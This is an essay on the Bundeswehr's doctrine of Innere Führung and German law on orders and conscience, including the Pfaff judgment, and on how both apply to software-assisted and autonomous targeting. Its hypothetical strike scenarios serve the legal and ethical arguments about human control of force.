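# Innere Führung, the citizen in uniform and human judgment in automated warfare

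## What Innere Führung is and what automated warfare means

Innere Führung is the leadership doctrine of the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. Under it, soldiers keep the rights of citizens while they serve, owe obedience within the limits of law and conscience, and are responsible for their actions. The name means roughly "inner leadership", though the official English translation is "leadership development and civic education". West German planners developed the doctrine in the 1950s, as the country prepared to rearm.

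Automated warfare is a looser term for the use of software to do work that soldiers used to do themselves in finding and attacking targets, from sorting drone pictures to steering a munition in the last seconds of its flight. It includes both software that only advises and software that acts. Innere Führung presupposes a person who looks at a situation, understands an order and judges both, so it matters to the doctrine how much of the looking and judging passes to machines.

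### The armies West Germany did not want again

Service regulation A-2600/1, the federal defence ministry's binding text on Innere Führung, gives the historical reasons for the doctrine. Its second version, *Innere Führung* (Bundesministerium der Verteidigung, 2017), presents two earlier German armies as warnings. The Weimar Republic took over forces whose internal order came from the Empire, and its army, the Reichswehr, was a "state within the state" with loyalties of its own. Under Hitler, the Wehrmacht increasingly became a compliant instrument of National Socialism. In the ministry's wording, armed forces were partly guilty participants in the regime and partly misused by it.

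The Reichswehr and the Wehrmacht failed in opposite ways: the first obeyed the republic too little, and the second obeyed a criminal government too well. Stricter discipline would not have corrected the Wehrmacht's failure, and more independence for officers would have made the Reichswehr's worse. A new army therefore needed soldiers who would both firmly submit to elected politicians and be capable of refusing orders. Most of the difficulty in Innere Führung comes from combining these two requirements.

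In October 1950 a group of military experts met at Himmerod, a monastery in the Eifel hills, to plan a West German contribution to the defence of Western Europe. They met in strict secrecy because the war had ended five years before and the country had no army. Eva Högl, then the German parliament's commissioner for the armed forces, counts fifteen of them in *Staatsbürger in Uniform* (2023) and calls their paper, the Himmerod memorandum, the blueprint for the Bundeswehr. As the Cold War set in, many states were discussing how to organise a modern army internally and what would make its soldiers fight. Part of the Himmerod group's answer was that character formation had to accompany military training.

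Högl describes the group as gathered around Wolf Graf von Baudissin, whose name is still associated with the doctrine, though he was one of several people who developed it. Born in 1907, he joined the Reichswehr in 1926 and served in the Second World War as a captain on the General Staff under Rommel. Australian troops captured him in North Africa in 1941. In a prison camp in Australia, he organised classes in which prisoners taught one another what they knew to prepare for civilian life. After Himmerod he continued to work on the planning, then joined the Bundeswehr as a colonel in 1956 and left as a lieutenant general in 1967.

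The first 101 soldiers took up service on 12 November 1955. Högl writes that a clear break with the Wehrmacht was a basic condition for the men at Himmerod, but by her own account the break was incomplete in the barracks in the early years. Instructors often kept using Wehrmacht methods, and the deaths of young soldiers in training made headlines across the country. Some superiors dismissed the new doctrine as making their men soft. Högl names none of these opponents and gives no numbers, and her office exists partly to guard the doctrine, so her article is good evidence that the complaint circulated, but not of how many officers shared it.

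The complaint amounts to a claim that soldiers with rights and opinions will fight worse. The ministry replies in A-2600/1 that Innere Führung secures the maximum of both military performance and freedom. Taken literally, this cannot always be true, because the two sometimes conflict. The Bundeswehr's *Handbuch Innere Führung* (2023), a guide by about forty authors from the forces and the reserve, is more careful and refers to a workable balance between civil liberties and military necessities.

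### The regulation and the citizen in uniform

The regulation took effect on 28 January 2008 as ZDv 10/1, and the ministry later renumbered it under a new system, as the cover sheet of the Bundesministerium der Verteidigung's *Innere Führung* (2014) shows. The defence minister approved the first version, but a head of section approved version 2, in force from 6 November 2017, which suggests that the revision was editorial and did not change doctrine. The Bundeswehr's *Innere Führung*, an undated brochure edition, supports this reading because its opening chapters differ from the 2017 text in little more than grammar and feminine forms.

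The ministry set 5 November 2022 as the deadline for reviewing version 2. A year later, the handbook still cited A-2600/1 and quoted its paragraph 107, which calls Innere Führung the intellectual and moral foundation of the forces. The cover of *Führungsaufgabe im Wandel* (2025), an issue of the forces' own journal on the doctrine, the Zeitschrift für Innere Führung, lists Innere Führung under the heading "constancy". This evidence suggests continuity in the doctrine, but it does not prove that the ministry has kept the wording unchanged in 2025 and 2026.

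Official definitions were slow to arrive. According to the Bundeswehr's handbook, its predecessor of 1957 explained many terms without ever defining Innere Führung itself. An internal competition at the Bundeswehr's school for the doctrine produced a first description in 1960, and in 1981 the school, by then renamed a centre, published the four aims that soldiers still learn by the acronym LIMO. The Bundesministerium der Verteidigung sets them out as follows in the 2017 text:

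- Legitimation: soldiers should know the ethical, legal, political and social reasons for what they do.
- Integration: the forces should remain part of the state and of society.
- Motivation: soldiers should do their duty conscientiously, accept responsibility and practise "conscience-guided obedience", which means obedience that includes their own judgment of the order.
- Inner order: life inside the forces should follow the law and still serve the mission.

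Innere Führung is the way the values and norms of the Basic Law, the German constitution, take effect inside the armed forces.

The citizen in uniform is the ideal that embodies Innere Führung. The ministry requires such a soldier to be a free personality, act as a responsible citizen and stay ready for the mission. Under the constitution, fundamental rights bind members of the Bundeswehr everywhere and at all times, which is why soldiers are citizens in uniform. In principle, they have the same fundamental rights as everyone else. Statutes restrict some of these rights for military reasons but must leave their core intact. Under the regulation, service includes risking one's own life and, in the last resort, killing in combat, and soldiers make decisions of conscience above all on operations.

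In practice this gives subordinates more room than the word "obedience" suggests. The staff of the Zentrum Innere Führung, the centre that teaches the doctrine, write in the Bundeswehr's handbook that soldiers should follow orders from insight and not only under compulsion. They say soldiers should depart from an order that events have plainly overtaken and may refuse one on grounds of conscience. The Soldiers Act, the statute on military service, sets the legal limits. The staff add that soldiers are in no way small cogs in a large machine.

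Much of A-2600/1 binds the institution, so the regulation is more than a code of ethics for individual soldiers, although it does list virtues from bravery to sound moral judgment. Soldiers may not suffer for using their rights, and the law limits what a superior can order. Soldiers take part in decisions through elected representatives, and elected politicians take precedence over generals. Soldiers can also complain to the parliamentary commissioner, whose statute refers to the "principles of Innere Führung", although the legislature never spelled them out. In 2022 the commissioner dealt with 4,000 cases, 2,343 of them personal petitions, according to Högl.

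Innere Führung is also distinct from morale, which is the willingness of troops to fight and bear hardship. An army can have high morale in a criminal war, whereas Innere Führung aims at willingness based on reasons a citizen could accept. The difference has become harder to see since Russia's attack on Ukraine. General Carsten Breuer, the Bundeswehr's highest-ranking soldier, writes in his foreword to the Bundeswehr's handbook that fighting morale underlies all readiness and that soldiers must want to win. The handbook's twelve principles give the best possible accomplishment of the mission, and readiness, as the doctrine's main aim. The 2017 regulation does not rank its four aims in this way. The handbook does change the emphasis, although as a teaching aid it cannot amend the regulation.

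Innere Führung is also not a leadership technique. The technique that German officers prize is mission command, in which a superior states the aim and lets the subordinate decide how to achieve it. The ministry tells superiors to use mission command by preference, but claims only that it is the form of leadership that best suits the citizen in uniform. It concedes that mission command and Innere Führung come from very different periods of German military history. An army without any democratic constitution could also use mission command well.

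The Bundesministerium der Verteidigung declares the core of Innere Führung unalterable but says that its fields of application, such as training and leading people, must keep adapting to changing conditions, including technical ones. The ministry's regulation does not specify what counts as core and what counts as application for any particular machine.

### One strike from detection to assessment

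A photograph in the Zeitschrift für Innere Führung (2025) shows a patrol leader from a German reconnaissance battalion searching the surrounding terrain with a drone during the exercise Grand Eagle II in Lithuania in the late summer of 2025. In a real war, a drone like his might cross a wood where the enemy has hidden a howitzer. This wartime case is invented and simplified, but software can be used at every step of it.

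The first step is sensing. A soldier can watch the drone's video, or a program can pick out the few seconds that show something other than trees and combine them with a radar track and an intercepted radio signal. The program saves hours of watching, but nobody sees what it discards.

Then a person or a program has to identify the shape under the camouflage net, which may be a howitzer, a recovery vehicle or a farmer's harvester. An image-recognition program compares the shape with patterns it learned from examples and labels it, often with a confidence score. The score measures how well the picture fits those patterns, not whether soldiers may lawfully attack the vehicle. That also depends on things the picture may not show, such as who is standing next to the vehicle or whether the crew is trying to surrender.

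Suppose the headquarters now has forty reported objects and enough ammunition for six. Ranking software sorts them by criteria people chose beforehand: the threat each object poses, its distance, and how soon it is likely to move. An officer who looks only at the top six has accepted those criteria, even if no one has explained them.

Next the software proposes an attack. It picks a weapon to use against the howitzer, works out the flight time and the probable damage to a nearby farmhouse, and puts one or more options on the officer's screen. The military calls everything up to this point decision support, meaning that the system fuses data, ranks options or proposes targets, and a person decides.

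Release is the step at which a person becomes responsible for whether the use of force is lawful. Normally, the officer checks the proposal and gives the order, and an operator fires. A weapon with an autonomous function can operate without an order for each target. Once a person activates it, it selects a target, engages it, or does both without further human input. Ship-defence guns that shoot at incoming missiles have worked this way for decades because the crew has only seconds to respond.

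Say the officer chooses a loitering munition, a one-way armed drone that can search or wait over an area before it strikes. It circles above the wood and sends back pictures, and the operator marks the howitzer. Then jamming cuts the radio link. Depending on how engineers built the munition and what the commander has allowed, it either breaks off the attack or steers itself to the marked vehicle. The onboard recognition software that tracks the chosen target during jamming could, with different settings, also search the wood for any howitzer. These two uses are morally very different, although the weapon looks the same from the outside.

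After the impact, another drone films the site, and software can compare the images from before and after. A mistake at this stage matters as much as one at the start. If the software classifies a wreck as only damaged, a second munition may hit while medics are treating the crew. If it classifies an intact gun as destroyed, the gun keeps firing. The result also feeds into the next ranking.

### In, on and out of the loop

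The human role is usually described in relation to a loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the weapon attacks a target only after that person has acted to permit it, as when the operator marks the howitzer and releases the munition. A person on the loop watches while the system selects and engages targets by itself, and can stop it. People are out of the loop when nobody can intervene once the weapon is active, or when nobody who could intervene is watching.

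These labels are useful but imprecise. They describe how a weapon is set at a given moment, not what type of weapon it is, so the munition over the wood can begin its flight with an operator in the loop and, if it keeps searching after the link fails, end it with no operator involved. A supervisor on the loop who has half a minute and a clear picture can decide whether to stop an attack, but one who has two seconds can press a button without having time to judge. The labels also leave out what the person knows. The officer who released the strike was in the loop by any definition, but software had selected the video, named the object, put it near the top of a list and chosen the weapon before the officer looked.

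Human interaction is therefore worth distinguishing from human control. Human interaction is what a person does at the moment of selection or engagement, such as releasing the shot. Human control is wider and covers all the conditions through which people determine what a weapon does, including training, testing of the system, limits on the mission, the operator's understanding and the chain of command. A strike can involve human interaction with very little control behind it, while a ship's gun that fires by itself at missiles over open water may be under rather good control.

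Writing on Innere Führung has so far addressed automated warfare mostly in general terms. The Bundeswehr's handbook predicts that artificial intelligence combined with robotics will revolutionise warfare, and states that human responsibility for the use of new weapons must remain "indivisible". It also describes such technologies as a particular challenge to the doctrine's image of the human being. The cover line of the Zeitschrift für Innere Führung's *Moderne Kriegsführung* (2025) places modern war between high technology and moral limits, and since April 2026 the ministry has had a concept for artificial intelligence, K-9000/102. The principle of indivisible responsibility is hard to apply to the strike on the howitzer, in which programmers, analysts, an officer and an operator each did a part and none of them saw the whole.

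Under Innere Führung, a soldier judges an act of force and is then accountable for it. Can a soldier still do both when software has found and ranked the target and recommended firing, or has fired without human approval?

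## The legal limits of obedience and the soldier's conscience

German law requires soldiers to judge the orders they receive and sets the consequences of judging rightly or wrongly. The Soldiers Act (*Gesetz über die Rechtsstellung der Soldaten*, Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1956) contains the duties of superiors and subordinates, and the Military Penal Code (*Wehrstrafgesetz*, 1957) sets penalties for breaching them. Article 4 of the Basic Law protects freedom of conscience, and the leading judgment on how it applies to military orders concerns a major who refused to work on software.

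### Which orders a superior may give

Section 2 of the Military Penal Code defines an order as an instruction to behave in a particular way, which a military superior gives to a subordinate with a claim to obedience. The superior may give it in writing, orally or in another way, and it may apply to a single case or generally. Under the Soldiers Act, a superior is anyone authorised to give a soldier orders.

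Section 10(4) of the Soldiers Act limits that authority to orders that are given for service purposes and observe international law, statutes and service regulations. Superiors are responsible for their orders under section 10(5) and must supervise their subordinates under section 10(2). Under the Military Penal Code, a superior who abuses the power of command to make a subordinate commit a crime faces the penalty for that crime, and a court may raise the usual maximum to as much as double, within the general statutory limits.

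### When a soldier need not obey and when a soldier must not

Section 11 first requires soldiers to obey their superiors and carry out orders to the best of their ability, completely, conscientiously and without delay. It then sets out two kinds of exceptions.

An order is not binding if it violates human dignity or has no service purpose, and a soldier who ignores such an order is not guilty of disobedience. *Befehl und Gehorsam*, a set of training slides from a Bundeswehr school for air force sergeants, gives humiliation as an example of the first and an order to clean the boss's private car as an example of the second, which the soldier may still choose to obey.

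Under section 11(2), a soldier must refuse an order if carrying it out would be a crime, such as shooting a prisoner. The journal Ethik und Militär (2019) connects this rule with the Wehrmacht, whose soldiers committed atrocities because "orders are orders".

These exceptions do not cover every order that section 10 forbids. A superior who breaks a service regulation gives an unlawful order and is responsible for it, but section 11 does not mention service regulations. On the wording of the Act, the subordinate must still carry out the order unless some other ground for not obeying applies. A second Bundeswehr training text, also called *Befehl und Gehorsam*, accordingly treats the lawfulness of an order and its binding force as separate questions. According to the air force slides, soldiers in every position must ask both questions for themselves.

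A soldier can also carry out a forbidden order without being guilty. Under section 11(2) of the Soldiers Act and section 5 of the Military Penal Code, subordinates who commit a crime on orders are guilty only if they recognise that the act is unlawful, or if this is obvious from the circumstances they know. In a case about instructors who had staged mock hostage-takings with their subordinates, the BGH (2009), Germany's Federal Court of Justice, held that unlawfulness is "obvious" if anyone would see it without further reflection and beyond all doubt. A subordinate who merely has doubts and obeys is therefore not guilty. If a subordinate is guilty, section 5(2) lets the court reduce the sentence when the situation in which the order was carried out makes the guilt slight.

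Refusing an order is riskier than obeying it. Soldiers who openly defy a binding order, or who persist in refusing after the superior has repeated it, face up to three years in prison, even if no harm results. Section 22 of the Military Penal Code excuses some honest mistakes about whether an order is binding, but on stricter terms than section 5 excuses obedience.

| What the order really is | What the soldier believes and does | Result in criminal law |
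|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Believes it is lawful and obeys | Guilty only if the crime was obvious from the circumstances the soldier knew |
| Binding | Believes it would lead to a crime and refuses | No punishment for disobedience if the mistake was unavoidable |
| Binding | Believes for another reason that it is not binding and refuses | No punishment if the mistake was unavoidable and it was unreasonable to expect the soldier to use legal remedies first; otherwise the court may waive punishment only if the mistake was unavoidable |
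| Not binding | Believes it is binding and refuses anyway | The refusal is not unlawful |

The first two rows show that the law favours obedience when a soldier is in doubt. A soldier who obeys an order despite suspecting a crime is safe unless the crime was plain to see. Refusing is safe only if the suspicion is correct or a court finds the mistake unavoidable. This is reasonable because an army could hardly function if every doubt suspended an order, and the superior usually knows more and carries the responsibility. But the arrangement depends on the superior knowing more. If the officer and the operator rely on the same program, neither may be able to resolve the other's doubt.

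### Conscience as a separate ground

A soldier's conscience may also forbid obeying an order that serves a proper purpose and involves no crime. Article 4 of the Basic Law offers two different protections.

Article 4(3) protects people against armed service as such. The Deutscher Bundestag's English *Excerpt from the Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* states that nobody may be compelled against conscience "to render military service involving the use of arms". Soldiers who rely on it apply for recognition as conscientious objectors and leave the service. In *Anerkennung als Kriegsdienstverweigerer; Zeitsoldat im Sanitätsdienst der Bundeswehr; Rechtsschutzbedürfnis* (2012), the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (Federal Administrative Court) abandoned a line of case law from 1985 and decided that serving medical soldiers can apply as well. Applying does not necessarily release a soldier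 at once. *Kriegsdienst*, from the legal magazine LTO, recounts an older ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice held a conscript to his duty of obedience until the authorities had recognised him as an objector. For refusals that had caused no damage, the judges suggested dropping the case or granting clemency.

Article 4(1) declares freedom of conscience inviolable in general. The question in the case of Major Florian Pfaff was whether it covers the refusal of a single order by a soldier who has no objection to armed service and wants to stay in the Bundeswehr.

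### The Pfaff judgment

Pfaff was a career officer at the Streitkräfteamt, a central office of the armed forces, where he worked on a software project called SASPF. On 20 March 2003, the day the United States and Britain attacked Iraq, he declared that he would no longer take part, according to *HU macht Radio*, a programme by Humanistische Union, a civil-rights organisation that supported him. *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden* (Narr, 2006), a brochure that also takes his side, says he refused orders twice in April. Pfaff considered the war illegal and feared that the software would support it. The connection was fairly remote. In *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?*, Schultz calls the program software for a weapons system but also says the project was meant to make the Bundeswehr more efficient, so it may have had nothing to do with aiming weapons.

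Before refusing, Pfaff sought help from a military chaplain, a doctor, the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces and his disciplinary superior, according to Hebeler's 2006 commentary on the judgment, *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*. The superior could not rule out that the software would help the Bundeswehr take part in the war, and declined to comment on whether the war was legal. According to the Humanistische Union, Pfaff also spent a week under psychiatric examination, which found nothing wrong with him, and his superiors then ordered him to stop examining whether he was contributing to a crime. If this account is right, they forbade him to make the kind of check that the Bundeswehr teaches its soldiers to make.

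A military court found Pfaff guilty of a disciplinary offence and demoted him to captain. He appealed, and so did the disciplinary prosecutor, who wanted him dismissed from the forces. On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him (case 2 WD 12.04). Hebeler calls it the first decision in which a court accepted that freedom of conscience can release a soldier from a service order.

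The judges listed seven grounds on which a soldier may, or in some cases must, disobey. The first three are those in section 11: a violation of human dignity, the lack of a service purpose, and a crime. The fourth covers other defects in an order, for example that it is impossible, contradictory or out of date. The last three are an act that disturbs peace between nations, such as preparing a war of aggression; a conflict with the general rules of international law; and an order that is unreasonable once a court has weighed all the circumstances. The court discussed these at length but left open whether any of them applied to Pfaff, and decided the case on Article 4(1) alone.

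The court began with Section 11 of the Soldiers Act, which obliges soldiers to carry out orders *gewissenhaft* (conscientiously), a word that contains *Gewissen*, the German for conscience. It inferred that the legislature wanted soldiers to think about their orders, and that a soldier can therefore follow his conscience without breaking the Act. It then rejected the view that Article 4(3) alone governs soldiers' freedom of conscience. A soldier who has never applied for recognition as a conscientious objector can still invoke Article 4(1) against a particular order. Hebeler agrees with both steps, though he thinks the court spent more than ten pages on the second when there were no serious arguments against it.

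Earlier case law defines a genuine decision of conscience as a serious moral decision, concerned with good and evil, that a person experiences in a given situation as so binding that acting against it would cause grave distress. A court examines whether the facts support the claim that the decision was serious, deep and, for this person, absolutely binding, not whether it was correct. Neither dislike of an order nor a political opinion is enough, and freedom of conscience does not entitle soldiers to live entirely by a law of their own. If a soldier's decision meets the test, superiors should offer an alternative task that does not conflict with the soldier's conscience.

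Hebeler describes the order Pfaff refused as not binding, but it lost its force only for Pfaff, because of his conscience. Another officer could have taken over his work. An order to humiliate a recruit, by contrast, is not binding on anyone. Conscience therefore protects individual soldiers without settling whether the army may carry on with the project.

### Criticism and later practice

Much of the dispute concerned nearly thirty pages on the Iraq war. The court found that neither the Security Council resolutions on Iraq nor the right of self-defence justified the attack, but it did not go as far as calling the war illegal. The earlier resolutions dealt with the liberation of Kuwait in 1990 and 1991, and the threat of "serious consequences" in Resolution 1441 of 2002 did not authorise force. The court also had grave concerns under international law about German support for the war, including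 overflight rights.

Schultz thinks the court should have gone further. If taking part in the war was unlawful, that alone would have justified disobedience. By speaking only of grave concerns, he argues, the court shifted the burden to individual soldiers and their consciences. Hebeler, by contrast, objects that the court had no reason to examine the war's legality, because its own test concerns what the soldier believed. On this view, the legal dispute over Iraq could at most make Pfaff's conflict of conscience more credible, and a short remark would have been enough for that.

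Hebeler is right under the test the court adopted, but Schultz identifies a real drawback of that test. Article 4(1) does not protect an officer who calmly concludes that an operation is illegal but feels no absolute moral compulsion. That officer has to rely on the grounds the court left open. Some newspapers had the opposite worry, that soldiers were now free to refuse any unwelcome order. Hebeler finds this fear almost entirely unfounded on a careful reading, and the strictness of the test supports him.

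The defence ministry tried to limit the effect of the Pfaff judgment. According to the Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007), internal guidance for the Bundeswehr's legal advisers and law teachers aimed to minimise the effect of conscientious refusals on readiness while still respecting freedom of conscience. The ministry also objected to soldiers relying on a burden that might fall on their consciences only in the future. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 16/1921* (2006), a parliamentary question with the government's reply, quotes a further passage in which the ministry argued that even if the Iraq war had been a war of aggression, individual soldiers could not have relied on the criminal ban on preparing such a war. The members of parliament who asked the question thought this reversed the judgment's meaning. The ministry's guidance to its lawyers cannot overrule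 a court. In October 2005, Lieutenant Colonel Jürgen Rose sent a copy of the judgment to his chief of staff, which began a long dispute about his own freedom of speech. The review vorgänge's *Meinungsfreiheit für Soldaten* (2017) recounts the affair and calls the significance of the Pfaff decision almost epochal.

Twenty years later, the same division of the court reached a very different outcome in the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis; wiederholte Verweigerung von Befehlen zu COVID-19-Impfung* (2025), upholding the removal from service of a soldier who had repeatedly refused orders to be vaccinated. The provisions listed at the head of the judgment include the rights to bodily integrity and free expression but not Article 4, so the decision does not look like a retreat from Pfaff. It does show that a soldier who refuses orders can be removed from service if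 a court finds no valid ground for the refusal.

### An order to release a target that software proposed

None of these judgments concerns artificial intelligence, so applying the statutes to it requires reasoning from their wording. In the invented case of the howitzer in the wood, the officer accepts the software's proposal and tells the operator to fire.

Only the officer has given an order, because the program has no authority to command soldiers. The officer who rejects its proposal therefore disobeys nobody. If a higher commander has instructed the officer to follow the software's ranking, that instruction is an order, and the officer can test it like any other. An order can take any form, including a line on the operator's screen. But if the software forwarded a firing task by itself and no superior had ordered soldiers to carry out such tasks, the operator would have no duty to obey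 it, even though the message would look the same.

Here the operator can refuse a specific act, the attack on this vehicle. The operator must refuse if the vehicle is plainly a farmer's harvester, or if the crew is standing beside the gun with raised hands. To recognise the crime, the operator has to know what the object is, who is near it and what harm the strike will probably do. Under Section 5, whether the crime is obvious depends on the circumstances the subordinate knows, and software partly determines what those are. If the program discarded the few seconds of video that showed medics arriving, the crime is not obvious to the operator, who is then innocent even if the strike kills the medics.

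Suppose the screen shows the medics' vehicle as a military truck with a confidence score of 60 per cent. The score is a reason for doubt, and the duty to act conscientiously supports asking before firing. On the Federal Court of Justice's reading, however, the score does not make a crime obvious. An operator who still refuses because of the score alone, after the officer has repeated the order, risks prosecution if the target turns out to be lawful. How much time the operator has to ask depends on the speed of the system.

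The officer cannot use section 5 in the same way, because it protects subordinates who act on orders, and a recommendation is not an order. An officer who made a mistake about the target would have to rely on the ordinary criminal law of error and negligence.

Conscience could support a wider refusal. If an operator's conscience forbids killing anyone whom no human has identified, a court would ask only whether that moral conviction is serious, deep and binding for the operator. An objection that the program makes too many mistakes would probably fail the Pfaff test on its own, because it is a technical opinion. Protection of conscience could also extend to soldiers who do not operate weapons. A sergeant ordered to label pictures for training the recognition software is in a position much like Pfaff's, since the work contributes to attacks that may or may not happen.

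### An order to switch a weapon to autonomous engagement

Suppose instead that the officer orders the operator to set the loitering munition to search the wood and attack any howitzer it finds. This is also an instruction to behave in a particular way, so sections 10 and 11 apply in full. But the operator has no individual target to assess, because the weapon will select it later. The operator can accept or refuse only the setting and the area and period in which it applies.

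To judge whether an order to launch such a munition is criminal, the operator needs to know which objects it attacks, how often it confuses them with others in this terrain and weather, who may enter the area before it stops searching, and whether anyone can call it back. If the operator knows that refugees are crossing the wood on tractors and that the munition cannot distinguish tractors from gun carriages, the order may be obviously criminal before the weapon has found anything. Usually the operator will know something less definite, perhaps an error rate from tests elsewhere. Section 11(2) forbids obedience when a crime *would* result. A small chance of a mistaken strike does not meet that condition by itself, any more than the known inaccuracy of artillery makes every order to fire criminal.

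If an internal regulation prohibits this setting, the officer who orders it breaches section 10(4), but the unlawful order may still be binding. On the wording of section 11, the operator would have to switch the weapon over and complain afterwards. A court might disagree, since section 22 of the Military Penal Code introduces its list of non-binding orders with "in particular", which leaves room for others. Still, a rule on human control that exists only in a service regulation limits what superiors may order more reliably than it gives subordinates a right to refuse.

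Human dignity would be a stronger ground. Section 11 does not specify whose dignity an order has to violate. If leaving the choice of a human target to a machine violates the dignity of the person it kills, the order to activate the weapon is not binding, however accurate the weapon is. No German court appears to have ruled on this. The premise is disputed as part of the wider argument about whether conscience and dignity require human control of force.

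An individual soldier can make a claim of conscience without waiting for an answer. Someone who believes that no machine may choose whom to kill holds the kind of unconditional moral conviction the Pfaff test describes. The ministry would again object to claims based on future burdens, because the weapon has not harmed anyone when it is activated. Yet the harm Pfaff feared was also in the future and uncertain, and he won. The practical difficulty is finding an alternative task. Pfaff's superiors had time to give his work to someone else, but a crew under missile attack has no time to replace an operator. A soldier with this objection would have to learn that the post includes autonomous settings before taking it up, and object then.

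### An engagement for which nobody received an order

In the third case, the operator launches the munition against one marked howitzer. Jamming cuts the link, the munition loses track of the howitzer, and a setting the crew did not know about makes it search again. It attacks a second vehicle two kilometres away.

At the moment of this attack, no superior is giving a subordinate an order. The software's signal to release the warhead is a command only in the technical sense. Section 11 therefore has no order to apply to, and section 5 cannot excuse anyone for the second strike as an act on orders. No soldier can refuse to carry out the strike either. An operator who still had a link could abort the attack, and could disregard an order to let a plainly criminal attack continue, but in this case the link is gone.

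The law can still apply to the earlier decisions to approve the weapon for use and choose its setting, and to the officer's order to launch it. General orders count as well as individual ones, so a standing instruction to use the munition with automatic search would be subject to the same tests as the order to switch it on. The duty of supervision is of limited help, because the Military Penal Code punishes superiors who fail to supervise their *subordinates* and thereby cause serious consequences, and a munition is not a subordinate. An officer who let an untrained crew launch the weapon might be liable under this provision, but one whose well-trained crew launched a badly tested weapon probably would not be, although ordinary rules on negligence could still apply. The debate over the alleged responsibility gap concerns whether this leaves some harm for which no person can fairly be held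 responsible.

The crew's last chance to refuse is when they are ordered to launch, but it is a real chance only if they know what the munition does after it loses contact. Pfaff could ask his superior what the software was for, and he could base a judgment even on the answer that nobody could rule out its use in Iraq. A crew that believes it is launching a weapon at one marked gun has no reason to ask what the munition does after it loses contact.

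## The argument from conscience to human control of force

In German law, conscience can give a soldier a reason to refuse an order. Many German officers, politicians and ethicists also argue from conscience that a person must be involved in an attack. They reason that if armed force is legitimate only when people with a conscience answer for it, an army may not hand it over to machines.

Much of this argument comes from one book, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Bundeswehr der Zukunft* (2023), a 470-page collection on responsibility and artificial intelligence from the foundation associated with the Christian Democrats. Its contributors include generals, members of parliament, ethicists and representatives of the arms industry. They do not set out the argument in one place, but their claims fit together as follows:

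1. Lethal force is acceptable only if someone who can answer to law and conscience has decided on it.
2. A machine cannot answer to law or conscience.
3. A person's decision covers an attack only if that person could foresee the attack and judge it.
4. Therefore every attack needs human judgment good enough to cover it.

Without the requirement of foresight, the argument's standard would be very easy to meet, because a minister who had once approved a weapon would count as the person who decided on everything it later attacked.

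### Why a person has to decide

Högl and Jüngst, in *Innere Führung und Künstliche Intelligenz zusammen denken und gestalten*, start from the doctrine's picture of soldiers as responsible subjects who obey from insight. Earlier changes, such as missions abroad and a more diverse force, affected only parts of Innere Führung, but artificial intelligence affects this picture itself. If machines decided everything, soldiers would become spectators who may not even understand what a system does. Högl and Jüngst decline to set a general rule on when people must be able to intervene in most military uses of AI, but for weapons they hold that a human being must make the final decision on lethal force.

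Bodemann and Popp, a major general and a lieutenant colonel, argue in *Innere Führung im Zeitalter der Künstlichen Intelligenz* that the individual conscience is the last authority and that AI must not replace it. In their view, Innere Führung would end if humans no longer held final responsibility. They quote Baudissin, who wrote in 1954 that the deadlier and more far-reaching weapons become, the more necessary it is to have people behind them who know what they are doing. In a text from the Bundeswehr, Peter Tauber, a former state secretary in the defence ministry, adds that soldiers answer to the standards of the Basic Law as well as to their superiors. He cites a former chief of the armed forces, who said that a motivated professional without ties to those values is ultimately a mercenary.

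All this describes what a soldier should be, but it does not show that machines must not be allowed to attack. An army that let them do so would not force any soldier to obey blindly, and it might just employ fewer soldiers. The argument needs a further reason that concerns people other than the soldier, and its supporters usually find it in human dignity.

### The dignity of the person under attack

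The military ethicist Veronika Bock argues from the dignity of the person targeted. According to the summary of her chapter in *Bundeswehr of the Future*, the English overview by Lammert and Koch, dignity forbids turning people into objects and subjecting an individual to a purely instrumental calculation. A purely algorithmic process leaves out the ethical side of a life-and-death decision. Each step that removes soldiers from the decision chain also removes empathy and every consideration that follows from it.

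In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, the political scientist Sauer applies the argument explicitly to combatants, whom an enemy may lawfully kill. He concedes that the dead may not care whether a human or an algorithm killed them. But he worries that a society that permits killing by algorithm risks giving up basic humanitarian principles if killing in war no longer weighs on its collective conscience. He exempts self-defence from this objection.

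Artillery is a problem for Bock's version of the argument. A gun crew that fires at map coordinates twenty kilometres away never sees the people in the trench and has little opportunity to feel empathy for them, yet few people think that shelling a trench violates the soldiers' dignity in a way that shooting them would not. Her defenders could reply that somebody at least considered that there were people in the trench and judged the attack justified. That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend on judgment rather than empathy, and a commander can exercise judgment before a machine acts.

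German constitutional law gives the dignity argument only limited support. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. In *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, an interview published by Ethics and Armed Forces, the computer scientist Wolfgang Koch interprets the ruling as a ban on "algorithmization", because the legislature had wanted to relieve the pilot of responsibility through a set of rules. This reading stretches the judgment, since the court objected to sacrificing innocent passengers and found no violation of dignity where only the attackers were on board. The ruling therefore protects bystanders but does not establish that an enemy soldier has a right to be killed only by human decision.

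Sauer's argument about society is stronger, although he gives no evidence for his prediction about what a practice does to the people who allow it. The argument also supports his narrower proposal that the Bundeswehr do without systems that target only people, using profiles such as facial features, body temperature or gait. Such systems come closest to what Bock describes, whereas machines that search for incoming missiles do not raise the problem.

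Dignity is therefore an uncertain ground for a soldier to refuse an order to activate such a weapon. The claim that someone must have decided on the attack can rest instead on the simpler idea that killing needs a justification and somebody has to be able to give it.

### What counts as having decided

The gunner of a fire-and-forget missile picks out a tank, locks the missile's seeker on to it, fires and takes cover. Nobody can call the missile back, but a person chose the tank, and the missile only steers itself there. A missile that locks on after launch to whatever matches its target pattern in a certain area is a harder case. A sea mine is harder still, because the crew that lays it does not know which ship will set it off, or when.

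Requiring someone to choose each individual target would rule out sea mines, which navies may lawfully use. Requiring only that someone deployed the weapon would allow a landmine that kills a child twenty years after the war. The argument's supporters presumably want neither result.

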